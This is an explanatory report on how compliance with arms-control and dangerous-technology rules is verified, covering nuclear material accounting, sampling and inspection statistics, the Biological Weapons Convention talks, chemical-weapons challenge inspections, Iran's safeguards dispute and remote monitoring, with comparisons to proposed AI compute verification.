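# Surveillance-based verification of safety rules for dangerous technologies: design, costs and limits

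## What it takes to check a safety rule by watching

In arms control and the regulation of dangerous technologies, verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps an agreed rule. The inspected party is the state, firm or person being checked, and the inspector is the body that does the checking. Some of the evidence comes from people who walk through a plant, but much of it comes from cameras, seals, satellites, shipping records and sensors that transmit their readings to the inspector.

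The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the largest standing operation of this sort, checking that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. It carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does similar work with about 100 inspectors. Biological weapons have no inspectorate, and researchers and governments are still discussing what one for large AI systems could look like.

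States want verification because a rule that nobody can check may leave the honest party worse off than no rule. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players would both gain by cooperating but each does better by defecting. Better checking can allow deals that states could not make before. The paper's example is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which became possible after negotiators found new ways to verify missiles.

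### Five links, and how each one breaks

Every regime of this kind follows the same sequence of rule, declaration (the inspected party's own statement of what it holds or does), observation, judgement and response. The INF Treaty, a simple case, banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including the Soviet SS-20. Both governments declared their missiles and the sites where they built and kept them. For thirteen years about thirty American inspectors lived beside the missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

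The first way verification can fail is through the choice of rule. Harack and colleagues call a rule verifiable in theory only if keeping or breaking it produces evidence that could reach the inspector, which excludes rules about beliefs and intentions. A ban on missiles gives inspectors something to look for, because a missile is a long object that has to leave the factory. If the treaty had banned only missiles intended to intimidate Western Europe, the thirty inspectors at the gate could not have told whether a missile broke the rule.

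A declaration can be incomplete. If Moscow had left a second factory off the list, the inspectors at Votkinsk would not have learned about it. To find undeclared sites, the United States relied on satellites and spies, which need no permission from the other side. Specialists call this unilateral verification, while placing inspectors at a gate is cooperative verification. Observation at a declared site can fail in simpler ways, such as when a truck takes another exit or somebody tampers with a sensor.

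Inspectors at Votkinsk found it hard to judge what they saw, because the factory still made the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. A canister of about the right size was therefore weak evidence of a breach. Inspectors would miss breaches if they let every such canister pass, but objecting to all of them would produce false positives, alarms about a party that has broken no rule, and after enough of these people would ignore the alarms.

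The treaty eventually failed at the stage of responding to a suspected violation. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the treaty forbade. Inspections had ended in 2001, so the accusation rested on American intelligence, much of it secret. Russia denied it, and no court or agency had the power to decide the matter. The United States withdrew in 2019.

That last link, enforcement, is distinct from verification, which ends in a finding. Whoever has the power to act decides what follows a breach, such as sanctions, a cut in supplies, a lost licence or, in the extreme case, war. But the two affect each other. Some treaties let a state demand a "challenge inspection" of a site it suspects, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states have historically not made such demands when the suspect is backed by a great power. Fear of the consequences of responding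 to a breach can keep states from checking for one.

Detecting a breach also differs from deterring one. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* separates the two, and adds a third function, which is to let honest parties demonstrate that they are honest. A little arithmetic shows how far detection and deterrence can come apart. Suppose a cheat gains *G* if nobody notices and loses *L* if caught, and the chance of being caught is *p*. Cheating pays on average when

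(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*.

A penalty of two and a half times the gain leaves a cheater worse off on average even if inspectors catch only 30 per cent of breaches, but without a penalty, cheating is still worth trying even if they catch 90 per cent. This is one reason negotiators have accepted imperfect checks. US Secretary of State George Shultz testified about the INF Treaty in 1988 that "there is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification," but he judged the treaty's layers of procedures good enough.

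The inequality assumes that a cheat weighs the expected gains and losses. A penalty will not deter a group that does not mind getting caught or that needs to succeed only once. Detection helps against such a group only if it comes early enough for somebody to intervene.

### What makes a technology watchable

Some technologies are much easier to watch than others, and five features account for most of the difference.

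A safety rule is easier to check by watching when the dangerous activity needs a scarce input. If few suppliers provide a necessary material, machine or service, that input is a choke point, and an inspector can follow it from the supplier onwards. Size also helps, because large things are hard to hide. Harack and colleagues mention the naval limits of the early twentieth century, which had no cooperative inspection because governments thought it infeasible to hide a naval build-up. That was true of the number of ships but less true of their weight, and Italy and Japan both built cruisers well over the 10,000-ton limit.

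It also helps if forbidden use looks different from permitted use. Sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian use, so finding a tank of it is nearly conclusive evidence of a breach. A cluster of AI chips, however, can train a medical model one month and a cyberweapon the next. The time between breach and harm must be long enough for detection and response to make a difference. The inspected party must also be able to tolerate the exposure, since inspectors will see more than what they are looking for.

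| Test | Nuclear material | Chemical weapons | Pathogens | Large-scale AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce inputs | Good: plutonium and enriched uranium come from few, costly plants | Mixed: suppliers of some precursors are few, others are bulk chemicals | Poor: a tiny sample multiplies | Good: one company makes about 90% of the most advanced chips |
| Large, visible facilities | Mostly good: reactors show, centrifuge halls can hide | Mixed: a weapons line fits inside an ordinary plant | Poor: a small laboratory may do | Good now, weaker if training spreads over small sites |
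| Permitted and forbidden use differ | Mixed: enrichment is measurable, but one plant can make fuel or bomb material | Good for agents such as sarin, poor for precursors | Poor: vaccine and weapons work overlap | Poor: the same chips serve both |
| Time between breach and harm | Mixed: days to about a year, depending on the material | Mixed: long for a stockpile, short for one batch | Poor: cultures grow in days | Mixed: training takes weeks or months, copying a finished model far less |
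| Secrets the party can expose | Good for civil plants, poor for warheads | Mixed: firms guard their processes but accept inspection | Poor: drug companies and biodefence laboratories | Poor: models, methods and military uses |

These ratings are rough judgements, and several could change. The AI column is the oddest because its upper half resembles the nuclear column, while its lower half looks more like the biology one. The resemblance to nuclear technology is why so many proposals for AI start from compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes compute as necessary for frontier AI, detectable, quantifiable, concentrated in few hands, and excludable, meaning that someone can physically withhold it, unlike data or algorithms once copies have spread. The lower half is closer to biology because an inspector can know where the chips are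 without knowing what they are computing.

Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable today, but expect that they could become verifiable after about five years of serious effort. They expect this even under the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss, and that better algorithms will rapidly raise what a given amount of compute can do. The forecast depends on equipment that mostly has yet to be built and installed. Procedures that the OPCW adopted in 1997 still largely work because chemical weapons have changed little. An AI inspectorate would have to keep revising its procedures, because Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the cycle of change in AI capabilities at 6 to 24 months.

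### The Biological Weapons Convention

Pathogens do badly on all five tests, and the treaty that bans their use as weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), has no verification system. It opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. By 2022 it had 184 member states, according to CBW Events, which reports on the treaty's meetings.

The central rule of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) depends on purpose. Under this "general purpose criterion", which Richard Guthrie explains in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the ban covers everything relevant to the convention unless the holder has it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The advantage is that the ban extends to pathogens nobody has discovered yet. The drawback is that compliance depends on why someone has a thing. A fermenter that grows a vaccine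 strain this week could grow a weapon next week, and an inspector who photographed it this week would not know.

The Biological Weapons Convention sets a rule but provides few means of checking compliance. Member states are supposed to exchange annual reports on subjects such as laboratories and outbreaks, but many reports are missing or incomplete, and no inspector checks them. The treaty's permanent staff is a support unit of four people. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries hold a veto. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then built a secret, industrial-scale weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged only in 1992.

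To fill the gap, a special conference of governments in 1994 created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a protocol, an additional treaty with checks in it. Under the group's working draft (BWC Ad Hoc Group, 1997), each state would send an initial declaration to a new organisation within 60 days of the protocol's entry into force. The draft put the organisation, the number 60 and the word "verification" in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording still in dispute.

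By the spring of 2001 the group's chair, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text with declarations of the most relevant facilities, visits to some of them, and investigations of suspected breaches. That July the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support it, even with further changes. He argued that the measures would not catch a determined cheat, that visits would put biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk, and that the protocol could weaken export controls. The group worked by consensus, so American opposition was enough to stop the protocol. In December the United States asked the treaty's review conference to end the group's mandate, and the conference suspended its own proceedings without agreement.

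The main American objections were that the visits were too weak to expose violators and too intrusive for legitimate laboratories. In biology these can both be true. A weapons laboratory and a legitimate one may look the same, so an inspector learns almost nothing from a light visit, and a visit thorough enough to settle the question has to examine the strains and records that a drug company's business depends on. Supporters of the text, including the European Union, thought it would still make cheating harder and riskier. That seems right for a programme like the Soviet one, with its many sites and thousands of staff, but it is much less convincing for one small laboratory.

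Formal discussion of verification then lapsed for two decades. *Verifying the BWC*, a primer from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes how discussion resumed after the 2022 review conference set up a working group on strengthening the treaty. The United States had itself proposed a working group the year before.

Diplomats have since been negotiating a modest step, a mandate for another group to develop verification measures. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) would have the new group consider mandatory declarations, on-site and off-site checks, investigations of alleged breaches and a possible permanent organisation. The group would report to the review conference after next, due in 2032, thirty-one years after the protocol failed.

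By February 2026 delegations agreed that the new group should exist, but not on what it should discuss. Some held that verification requires legally binding measures, while others wanted a mix of binding and non-binding ones. The United States wanted to limit verification to the articles that ban the weapons and require their destruction. Other states wanted it to cover every provision, including the promise of peaceful cooperation in biology, which matters to countries shut out by other states' export controls. In August the Dutch facilitator offered a compromise with three headings, listed in a UN transcript of the session as prohibited activities, agents and toxins with their quantities, and equipment and means of delivery. Delegations accepted most of it.

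When that session closed, 93.5 per cent of the draft had at least informal agreement, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That figure overstates the progress of the talks, because each paragraph is provisional until the entire report passes, a single state can block the report, and Iran and Russia had both raised objections in recent sessions. The group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026 and runs for five days. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres, in a message to the meeting, noted that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance.

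### Two kinds of trust

Apart from the point about export controls, Mahley's complaints in 2001 were about whether the evidence would be any good and who would end up with it.

An inspector has to trust that the declaration is complete, that the sample came from the right tank, and that nobody has replaced the camera feed with an old recording. The inspected party has many opportunities to tamper with this evidence and sometimes a motive. It also needs some assurance that inspectors will collect only what the rule requires and that nothing they learn will reach a competitor or a military planner. Such leaks have happened before, as when data from inspections in Iraq reached intelligence services in the 1990s.

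More cameras and longer visits strengthen the evidence but also expose more of the inspected party's secrets. In the AI literature this is called the "transparency-security tradeoff", and Harack and colleagues regard it as the central political obstacle to some of the agreements they examine. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that even a data centre's location or capacity could reveal strategic information. It adds that rivals would need tamper-resistant monitoring equipment, which several countries would have to audit for secret backdoors. Both sides would have reason to distrust this equipment, since the owner could alter it and the inspector could hide a spying device inside.

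The choice of inspector affects both whether the evidence is believed and whether secrets are kept. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. In treaties among many, an international institution supplied the inspectors in 47.4 per cent of cases. The researchers argue that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. It is less clear that a secretariat would keep secrets better, since its staff come from many countries. At Votkinsk and in Utah, each government had inspectors at the other's gate, so either could retaliate in kind if the other abused its access. A state with many advanced data centres would have no such protection if its inspectors came from a state with none.

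## Declarations, material accounts and inspections

Every country with a full safeguards agreement gives the IAEA a list of its nuclear material and then reports each change. The first list is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. Much of the daily work of safeguards, the agency's term for its checking, is comparing a country's lists with what inspectors count, weigh and sample on site.

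### How a plant accounts for its plutonium

The method resembles stocktaking in a shop. The operator divides the plant into areas where staff can measure everything that enters or leaves, and about once a year measures whatever is inside. The IAEA (2022), in its *Safeguards Glossary*, gives the sum that follows:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and finds 590 kg at the end. According to the books, 600 kg should be there, so 10 kg is unaccounted for.

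A reactor or a storage hall holds its material in separate, numbered items such as fuel assemblies, so the difference between the recorded and measured amounts should be exactly zero. Any other result means that somebody has made a mistake or taken something. Plants that handle powder, liquid or gas almost never get zero. Reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent reactor fuel to extract the plutonium, are among the worst cases. Some plutonium sticks to pipes and filters, some leaves with the waste, and every weighing and chemical analysis has a small error. The difference can even be negative, as if the plant had gained plutonium.

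### Why 8 kg can disappear in a large plant

The IAEA expects a plutonium reprocessing plant to balance its material account with an uncertainty of about 1 per cent. For a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, this gives a standard error of 80 kg. Even if nothing is missing, the yearly balance will be more than 80 kg above or below zero in about one year out of three.

A "significant quantity" is the amount of nuclear material that the IAEA judges could be enough to make a bomb. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Both figures allow for losses during manufacture.

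Say the inspectors accept a 5 per cent chance of an alarm when nothing is missing. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, they have to set the alarm 1.645 standard errors above zero, at 132 kg. To catch a real loss 95 per cent of the time, they need the loss to lie another 1.645 standard errors above the alarm, so that measurement error rarely pulls the figure back under it:

smallest reliably detectable loss = (1.645 + 1.645) × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg.

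| True loss in a year | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 kg | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 132 kg | about 16 | 50% |
| 263 kg | about 33 | 95% |

Someone who takes enough plutonium for one bomb therefore raises the chance of an alarm from 5 to 6 per cent. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did a similar calculation in 1990 for Japan's Rokkasho plant and got 246 kg (Lyman 2005, *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*). The IAEA used this formula for a time as a relaxed standard for large plants, then dropped it. Edwin Lyman, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, suggests that dropping the standard may have served to conceal how poorly the method performs.

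Lyman also thinks inspectors should tolerate more false alarms, as passengers do at airports. This would have a limited effect, because the measurement error would still be large. Even if inspectors accepted a false alarm in one year out of five, the smallest loss they could reliably detect would be about 199 kg. With the 1 per cent false alarm rate that the IAEA's glossary gives as typical, it would be 318 kg.

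The 8 kg figure may itself be too high. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces estimates of how much plutonium a 20-kiloton bomb needs, made by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. The estimates range from 3 kg for a highly skilled builder to 6 kg for one with little technical skill.

### What narrows the gap

One remedy is to balance the account more often. Under "near real time accountancy", the operator keeps running figures for every container and tank and shares them promptly with the IAEA. A monthly balance covers about 667 kg, which brings the standard error below 7 kg and the reliably detectable loss down to 22 kg. These figures are optimistic because they leave out the difficulty of measuring the material in pipes and tanks while the plant is running.

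More frequent accounts also help much less against a slow theft than a sudden one. Somebody who wants 8 kg in a year can take two-thirds of a kilogram a month. Inspectors can add up the twelve monthly figures, and if the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, making the smallest detectable loss over the year about 76 kg. But an instrument that reads slightly high in January will probably still do so in December, and repeating the measurement does not remove that error. If all of the error repeats this way, the smallest detectable loss is again 263 kg.

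The other remedy is to rely less on subtraction and more on watching the routes by which stolen plutonium could leave the building. Inspectors find these routes by comparing the plant with its drawings, then put cameras, seals and radiation detectors on them. Where a plant holds a lot of plutonium, inspectors may be present continuously. I don't put a percentage on this protection because it depends on whether anyone has overlooked a route.

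Material accounting has a mixed record at working plants. At a Japanese plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, powder stuck to the inside of the sealed cabinets where staff handled it, and by 1994 the missing amount had grown to about 69 kg. The operator could measure the residue from outside only to within about 15 per cent, or 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity. It asked the operator to cut the cabinets open, but the operator refused until an American campaign group made the dispute public. The clean-up cost $100 million and lasted until late 1996, when the operator announced that less than 10 kg remained unexplained.

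In 2005 a pipe at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, turned out to have been leaking for months, with about 190 kg of plutonium in the spilled liquid. In 2001 the plant's owner and the European inspectorate had jointly described its near-real-time accounting as fully operational. Lyman calls that claim a bluff. Still, the plant's material accountants noticed a problem before any of the safety instruments detected one, although they took about eight months. The IAEA estimates that a prepared state needs one to three weeks to turn pure plutonium compounds into weapon parts, so accounting this slow can catch a large loss, but too late to stop a bomb.

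### How many containers to open

Thieves who hide a loss within the measurement error don't need to falsify the records. They can instead take plutonium from containers and leave them recorded as full. The yearly account then shows no discrepancy, and inspectors can find the theft only by measuring what is in the containers.

They rarely have time to measure them all. The IAEA uses this formula for the number to check:

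*n* = *N*(1 − *β*^(1/*d*)), rounded up.

Here *n* is the number of items to measure and *N* is the number in the store. The inspectors accept a probability *β* of missing the theft. The fewest items a thief could empty to get the amount in question is *d*, which is that amount divided by the content of one item, rounded up.

If inspectors pick *n* of the *N* items at random, they miss any given emptied item with probability 1 − *n*/*N*, and they miss all *d* emptied items with probability roughly (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. Setting the second probability equal to *β* and solving for *n* gives the formula.

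Take a store of 200 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A thief who wants 8 kg has to empty four, so *d* = 4. If the inspectors accept a 10 per cent chance of missing this, they need

*n* = 200 × (1 − 0.1^(1/4)) = 200 × 0.438 ≈ 88 containers.

That is nearly half the store. For a 50 per cent chance of detection, inspectors need to measure only 32 containers, and for a 20 per cent chance, only 11. If 4 kg were enough for a bomb, the thief would have to empty only two containers, and the inspectors would have to measure 137 to keep the chance of missing the theft at 10 per cent.

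The thief could instead take a little from many containers. Removing half a kilogram from each of sixteen also yields 8 kg. The inspectors then need a sample of only 27, because more containers are falsified, but they must be able to detect the loss of a quarter of the contents. If the thief takes 40 grams from every container in the store, any sample will include a falsified one, but only a measurement accurate to better than 2 per cent will reveal the loss. Inspectors therefore check many items with a quick instrument and a few with a slow, precise one. The same formula would work for counting exported AI chips, which are also numbered items.

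### Why visits have to be unpredictable

Random selection matters for inspection dates as well as for containers. Suppose cheating at a plant takes one month and leaves no trace afterwards, and inspectors can make only three visits a year. If they always come in April, August and December, the operator can cheat in May without being caught. If they draw the three months by lot, an operator that chooses its month in advance has a three in twelve, or 25 per cent, chance of being caught, whichever month it picks.

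No other timetable improves on this. The chances of a visit in each of the twelve months must add up to three, so if one month has more than a quarter, another has less, and an operator who works out the pattern will cheat when a visit is less likely. Game theorists call this kind of random choice a mixed strategy, and it protects the inspectors because the operator has no pattern to exploit.

An operator that knows the quota is three visits a year can wait for the third and then cheat without risk of inspection until the year ends. The third visit falls before December in three years out of four, so a patient operator usually gets at least one month to cheat, and it complies in the remaining years. To prevent this, the inspectors can hold a separate draw each month, with a one-in-four chance of a visit. They still make three visits in an average year, but the operator can no longer use past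 visits to predict the next.

Whether 25 per cent is enough depends on the penalty. If the penalty is two and a half times the gain, as in the earlier example, the break-even point is about 29 per cent. Three visits a year fall just short of that, but four, which give 33 per cent, are enough.

All this assumes that the evidence disappears within the month. If it lasted three months, a fixed visit every quarter would catch every breach, though sometimes late. Inspectors therefore value evidence that lasts. They wipe surfaces with clean cotton cloths and send the cloths to laboratories, which can identify single uranium particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across and measure how enriched the uranium is.

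The IAEA applies the same logic at fuel factories. Each day the operator sends figures on receipts, production and shipments to a secure electronic mailbox, without knowing whether inspectors are about to arrive. Inspectors come on random dates at short notice and compare the material on site with the figures the operator has already committed to. They sometimes visit two plants at the same time so that an operator cannot borrow material from one to hide a shortage at the other.

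### What inspectors have a right to see

A state has to agree to inspections beforehand, and the standard safeguards agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, limits them closely. Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week's notice elsewhere, though they may make some visits unannounced. On routine visits they may go only to agreed "strategic points" and look at agreed records. The agreement also caps the number of days they may spend at a plant. A state can turn down individual inspectors, and in 2023 Iran barred several of the most experienced ones.

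These limits suited a system that checked declared material. Iraq had such an agreement, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors given much wider powers by the UN Security Council uncovered a large secret enrichment programme, part of it in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The agency had learned almost nothing about this programme from Iraq's accounts of its declared uranium.

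The agency could already request a "special inspection" in such cases to gain access to further places, but it has to consult the state and obtain its agreement. When the IAEA asked to see two sites in North Korea in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model for the Additional Protocol, an agreement that states may sign on top of the standard one. It is meant to let the agency check that a state's declaration is complete as well as correct. A state that accepts it reports much more, including research that uses no nuclear material, every building on a nuclear site, and exports of certain equipment. Inspectors can ask for "complementary access" to the places it reports with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site, and can take samples at other locations they name.

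The protocol forbids the agency to check the additional information "mechanistically or systematically", so inspectors can visit many of these places only to resolve a question. The board must still approve any sampling across a whole region. The protocol is also voluntary. Iran signed it in 2003, never ratified it, and stopped applying it in 2021.

The IAEA can reduce routine inspections at some declared plants when the state has the protocol in force and the agency finds no sign of hidden activity. Lyman objects that this weakens checks on known material for the sake of a search for hidden sites that may fail, and notes that the IAEA's head of safeguards conceded that the protocol could not guarantee the discovery of every secret site. The objection is strong for a plant like Rokkasho, where the material accounts are already too imprecise, but weaker for an ordinary power reactor, where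 inspectors can count the fuel assemblies.

### The challenge inspection that nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives its members a much stronger right on paper. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place on another member's territory, declared or not, and that member has no right to refuse. The treaty's executive council can stop a challenge inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. Most inspections under the treaty are routine. The American Chemical Society counted more than 5,500 of them in over 80 countries between April 1997 and June 2014, and describes them as cooperative visits to confirm what a state has declared.

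Governments accepted such a broad right because of managed access, a set of rules that lets the inspected party cover or withhold sensitive things unrelated to the treaty. The host may remove papers, shroud equipment and switch off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to checking for listed chemicals, so that samples reveal no trade secrets. It may also limit inspectors to a certain number of rooms, which they choose at random. If the host withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the withheld item or area has nothing to do with chemical weapons. The Additional Protocol contains a similar rule for nuclear sites.

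The weak point is that the host can keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country. During that time, the host must record the vehicles that leave, and inspectors may watch the exits, but the host could still scrub a small laboratory.

No state has publicly requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force, despite many accusations of violations. The United States, for example, accused Iran for years without requesting one. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in April 2018, after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma, instead of launching air strikes a week later.

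States have several reasons to avoid requesting a challenge inspection. A clean result would help the suspect, and the accuser cannot be sure that the evidence will still be there when inspectors arrive. The accuser may have to reveal secret intelligence to name the right building, and the suspect can demand an inspection in return. Syria also had Russia's backing. Less confrontational options were available too. From 2014, the OPCW sent fact-finding missions to Syria without any state invoking the challenge procedure.

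No accuser has used the right to demand an inspection in almost three decades, so a cheat has little reason to expect one. Some governments hold that the right deters cheats even if nobody uses it, which may have been true in the first years.

Sudan became the latest test when The Washington Post reported evidence that its authorities had secretly stockpiled chlorine as a weapon and tested chlorine bombs. According to Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026), a report by a Russian state outlet, the head of the OPCW told its members in November 2026 that some of them had asked Sudan for an explanation under the same treaty article that contains the challenge procedure. She also offered Sudan technical help in looking into the reports. A request for clarification is milder than a challenge, and a member still unsatisfied after 60 days can ask for a special session of all the parties.

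The IAEA avoids part of this problem because its own staff decide when to request complementary access, and they do so often enough that a request is not an accusation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose going further in a future AI treaty, with inspections that start automatically when monitoring detects unusual computing activity. No government would have to accuse another, but governments would have to agree in advance on what counts as unusual. Any threshold low enough to catch a careful cheat would also trigger inspections of data centres that follow the rules.

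### Iran since June 2025

Until the summer of 2025, IAEA inspectors regularly measured Iran's enriched uranium. On 13 June, Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign, which the United States joined. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since.

Iran's last known stockpile of near weapons-grade material was an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent on the day the bombing began (EconoTimes, *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified*, 2026). At 60 per cent, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, has said Iran could build as many as ten bombs if it decided to. Davenport (2025), in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, thinks the stockpile probably survived the strikes.

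Inspectors should normally check such material every month, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). By December 2026 they had missed about seventeen checks in a row in Iran. The UN nuclear agency uses seals, cameras and visits to keep an unbroken record of where controlled material is, which it calls continuity of knowledge. It has lost that continuity in Iran.

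By February 2026 Iran had admitted inspectors at least once to every undamaged site except an unfinished power plant, the Associated Press reported in *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that inspectors visited only the Bushehr power reactor in the quarter before the IAEA board's November meeting.

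One enrichment plant, which Iran declared at Isfahan shortly before the war, has never been inspected. Inspectors were due there on the day the bombing began. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Commercial satellite images have shown regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran stored enriched uranium, but the agency cannot tell from them what the vehicles were carrying.

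Iran gives several reasons for keeping the sites closed. In November it told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was publicly threatening further attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities. Its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, had earlier insisted on an agreed procedure for inspecting sites damaged in war, according to *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026) by PressTV, an Iranian state broadcaster. Benari's *Iran demands IAEA condemn US and Israeli strikes before inspections* (2026) reports that at the end of November Iran added that the IAEA must condemn the strikes before demanding access. Iran has also said it is concerned that information given to the agency could leak.

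The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of refusing to cooperate with inspectors. In November they told the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that no technical obstacle prevents inspections, citing its director general, Rafael Grossi. They also said that inspectors have long been ready to return, and they hold that Iran's obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty continue regardless of what has happened to its nuclear sites.

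Iran's fear is partly reasonable, because an inspection report that gave the location of the surviving uranium would be very useful to anyone planning another strike. But the standard safeguards agreement already covers unusual circumstances in which a state needs to restrict access. It requires the state and the IAEA to make arrangements promptly so that the agency can still do its job. Iran and the IAEA agreed on a process in Cairo in September 2025, but Davenport reports that Iran took no steps to carry it out. Iran formally ended it that November, after the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding full cooperation.

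The dispute seemed close to a settlement in June 2026. Vice President JD Vance announced that Iran would let inspectors return, but a day later Iran's foreign ministry said it had no plans for inspections of the damaged facilities, according to Naharnet's *Iran says UN watchdog will not be allowed to inspect bombed nuclear sites* (2026). Grossi maintained that the American-Iranian memorandum required access, while Iran held that the key sites would stay closed until a final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*.

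Even full access might not let inspectors account for all the uranium. Before the war, they could check it container by container and would have noticed if one was missing. Bombs may since have burst some containers and buried others. One significant quantity is less than a tenth of the stockpile. If inspectors recovered nine-tenths of the uranium and Iran blamed the strikes for the rest, the inspectors might be unable to tell whether enough for a bomb was under the rubble or had been moved elsewhere.

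## Monitoring at a distance: seals, sensor networks and chip location

Inspectors seal a container after measuring it so that they don't have to measure it again at every visit. The IAEA's traditional seal is a metal cap, about the size of a large coin, that closes over the ends of a wire looped through the lid. Technicians photograph the random scratches inside the cap before inspectors use it. Months later, inspectors remove the seal and compare the scratches with the photograph to detect a forced cap or a copy. Newer seals send light round a fibre-optic loop and record the time of any break. Both kinds let inspectors find out afterwards that somebody opened the container, but neither keeps a thief out.

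Cameras cover places where material moves for legitimate reasons, such as the pool where a reactor's used fuel cools. They take still pictures at intervals that must be shorter than the quickest possible theft. If lifting a cask of fuel out of the pool takes an hour, a picture every ten minutes will catch it several times. The camera adds a cryptographic signature to each picture so that nobody can substitute an old one.

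The host country still controls the site, so it can withhold recordings or remove equipment. In February 2021 Iran began withholding footage from cameras it had accepted under its 2015 nuclear deal, and in June 2022 it took down 27 of them. The IAEA later said it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. New cameras could not restore that knowledge, because they would not show how many centrifuges Iran had built in the meantime.

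### Watching without permission

A state can monitor another from outside the other's territory, using satellites, radars and listening posts that it operates on its own. Arms-control treaties call these "national technical means". In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means or deliberately hide things from them.

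The treaty also restricted where each side could build large early-warning radars. In 1983 American satellites found one under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, where the treaty did not allow it. The Soviet government maintained for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, then admitted the violation in 1989. Such a radar is about the best case for satellite monitoring, because it is enormous, stands outdoors, takes years to build and must face a particular direction.

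Commercial satellites have since allowed people outside government to do this work. In 2021, researchers in California used purchased images to find about 120 missile silos under construction in the desert near Yumen, in western China. They could count the silos but could not tell how many would ever hold a missile.

### Listening for nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids every nuclear explosion, however small. It is not in force, because eight of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so and a ninth, Russia, has withdrawn its ratification. Most of the 321 planned stations in its monitoring network are nevertheless running, and they send their readings to a data centre in Vienna.

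| Sensor | Planned stations | What it picks up |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Vibrations in the ground, mainly from underground tests |
| Infrasound | 60 | Pressure waves in the air, too low to hear |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the oceans, which carries for thousands of kilometres |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles in the air and, at half of the stations, xenon gas |

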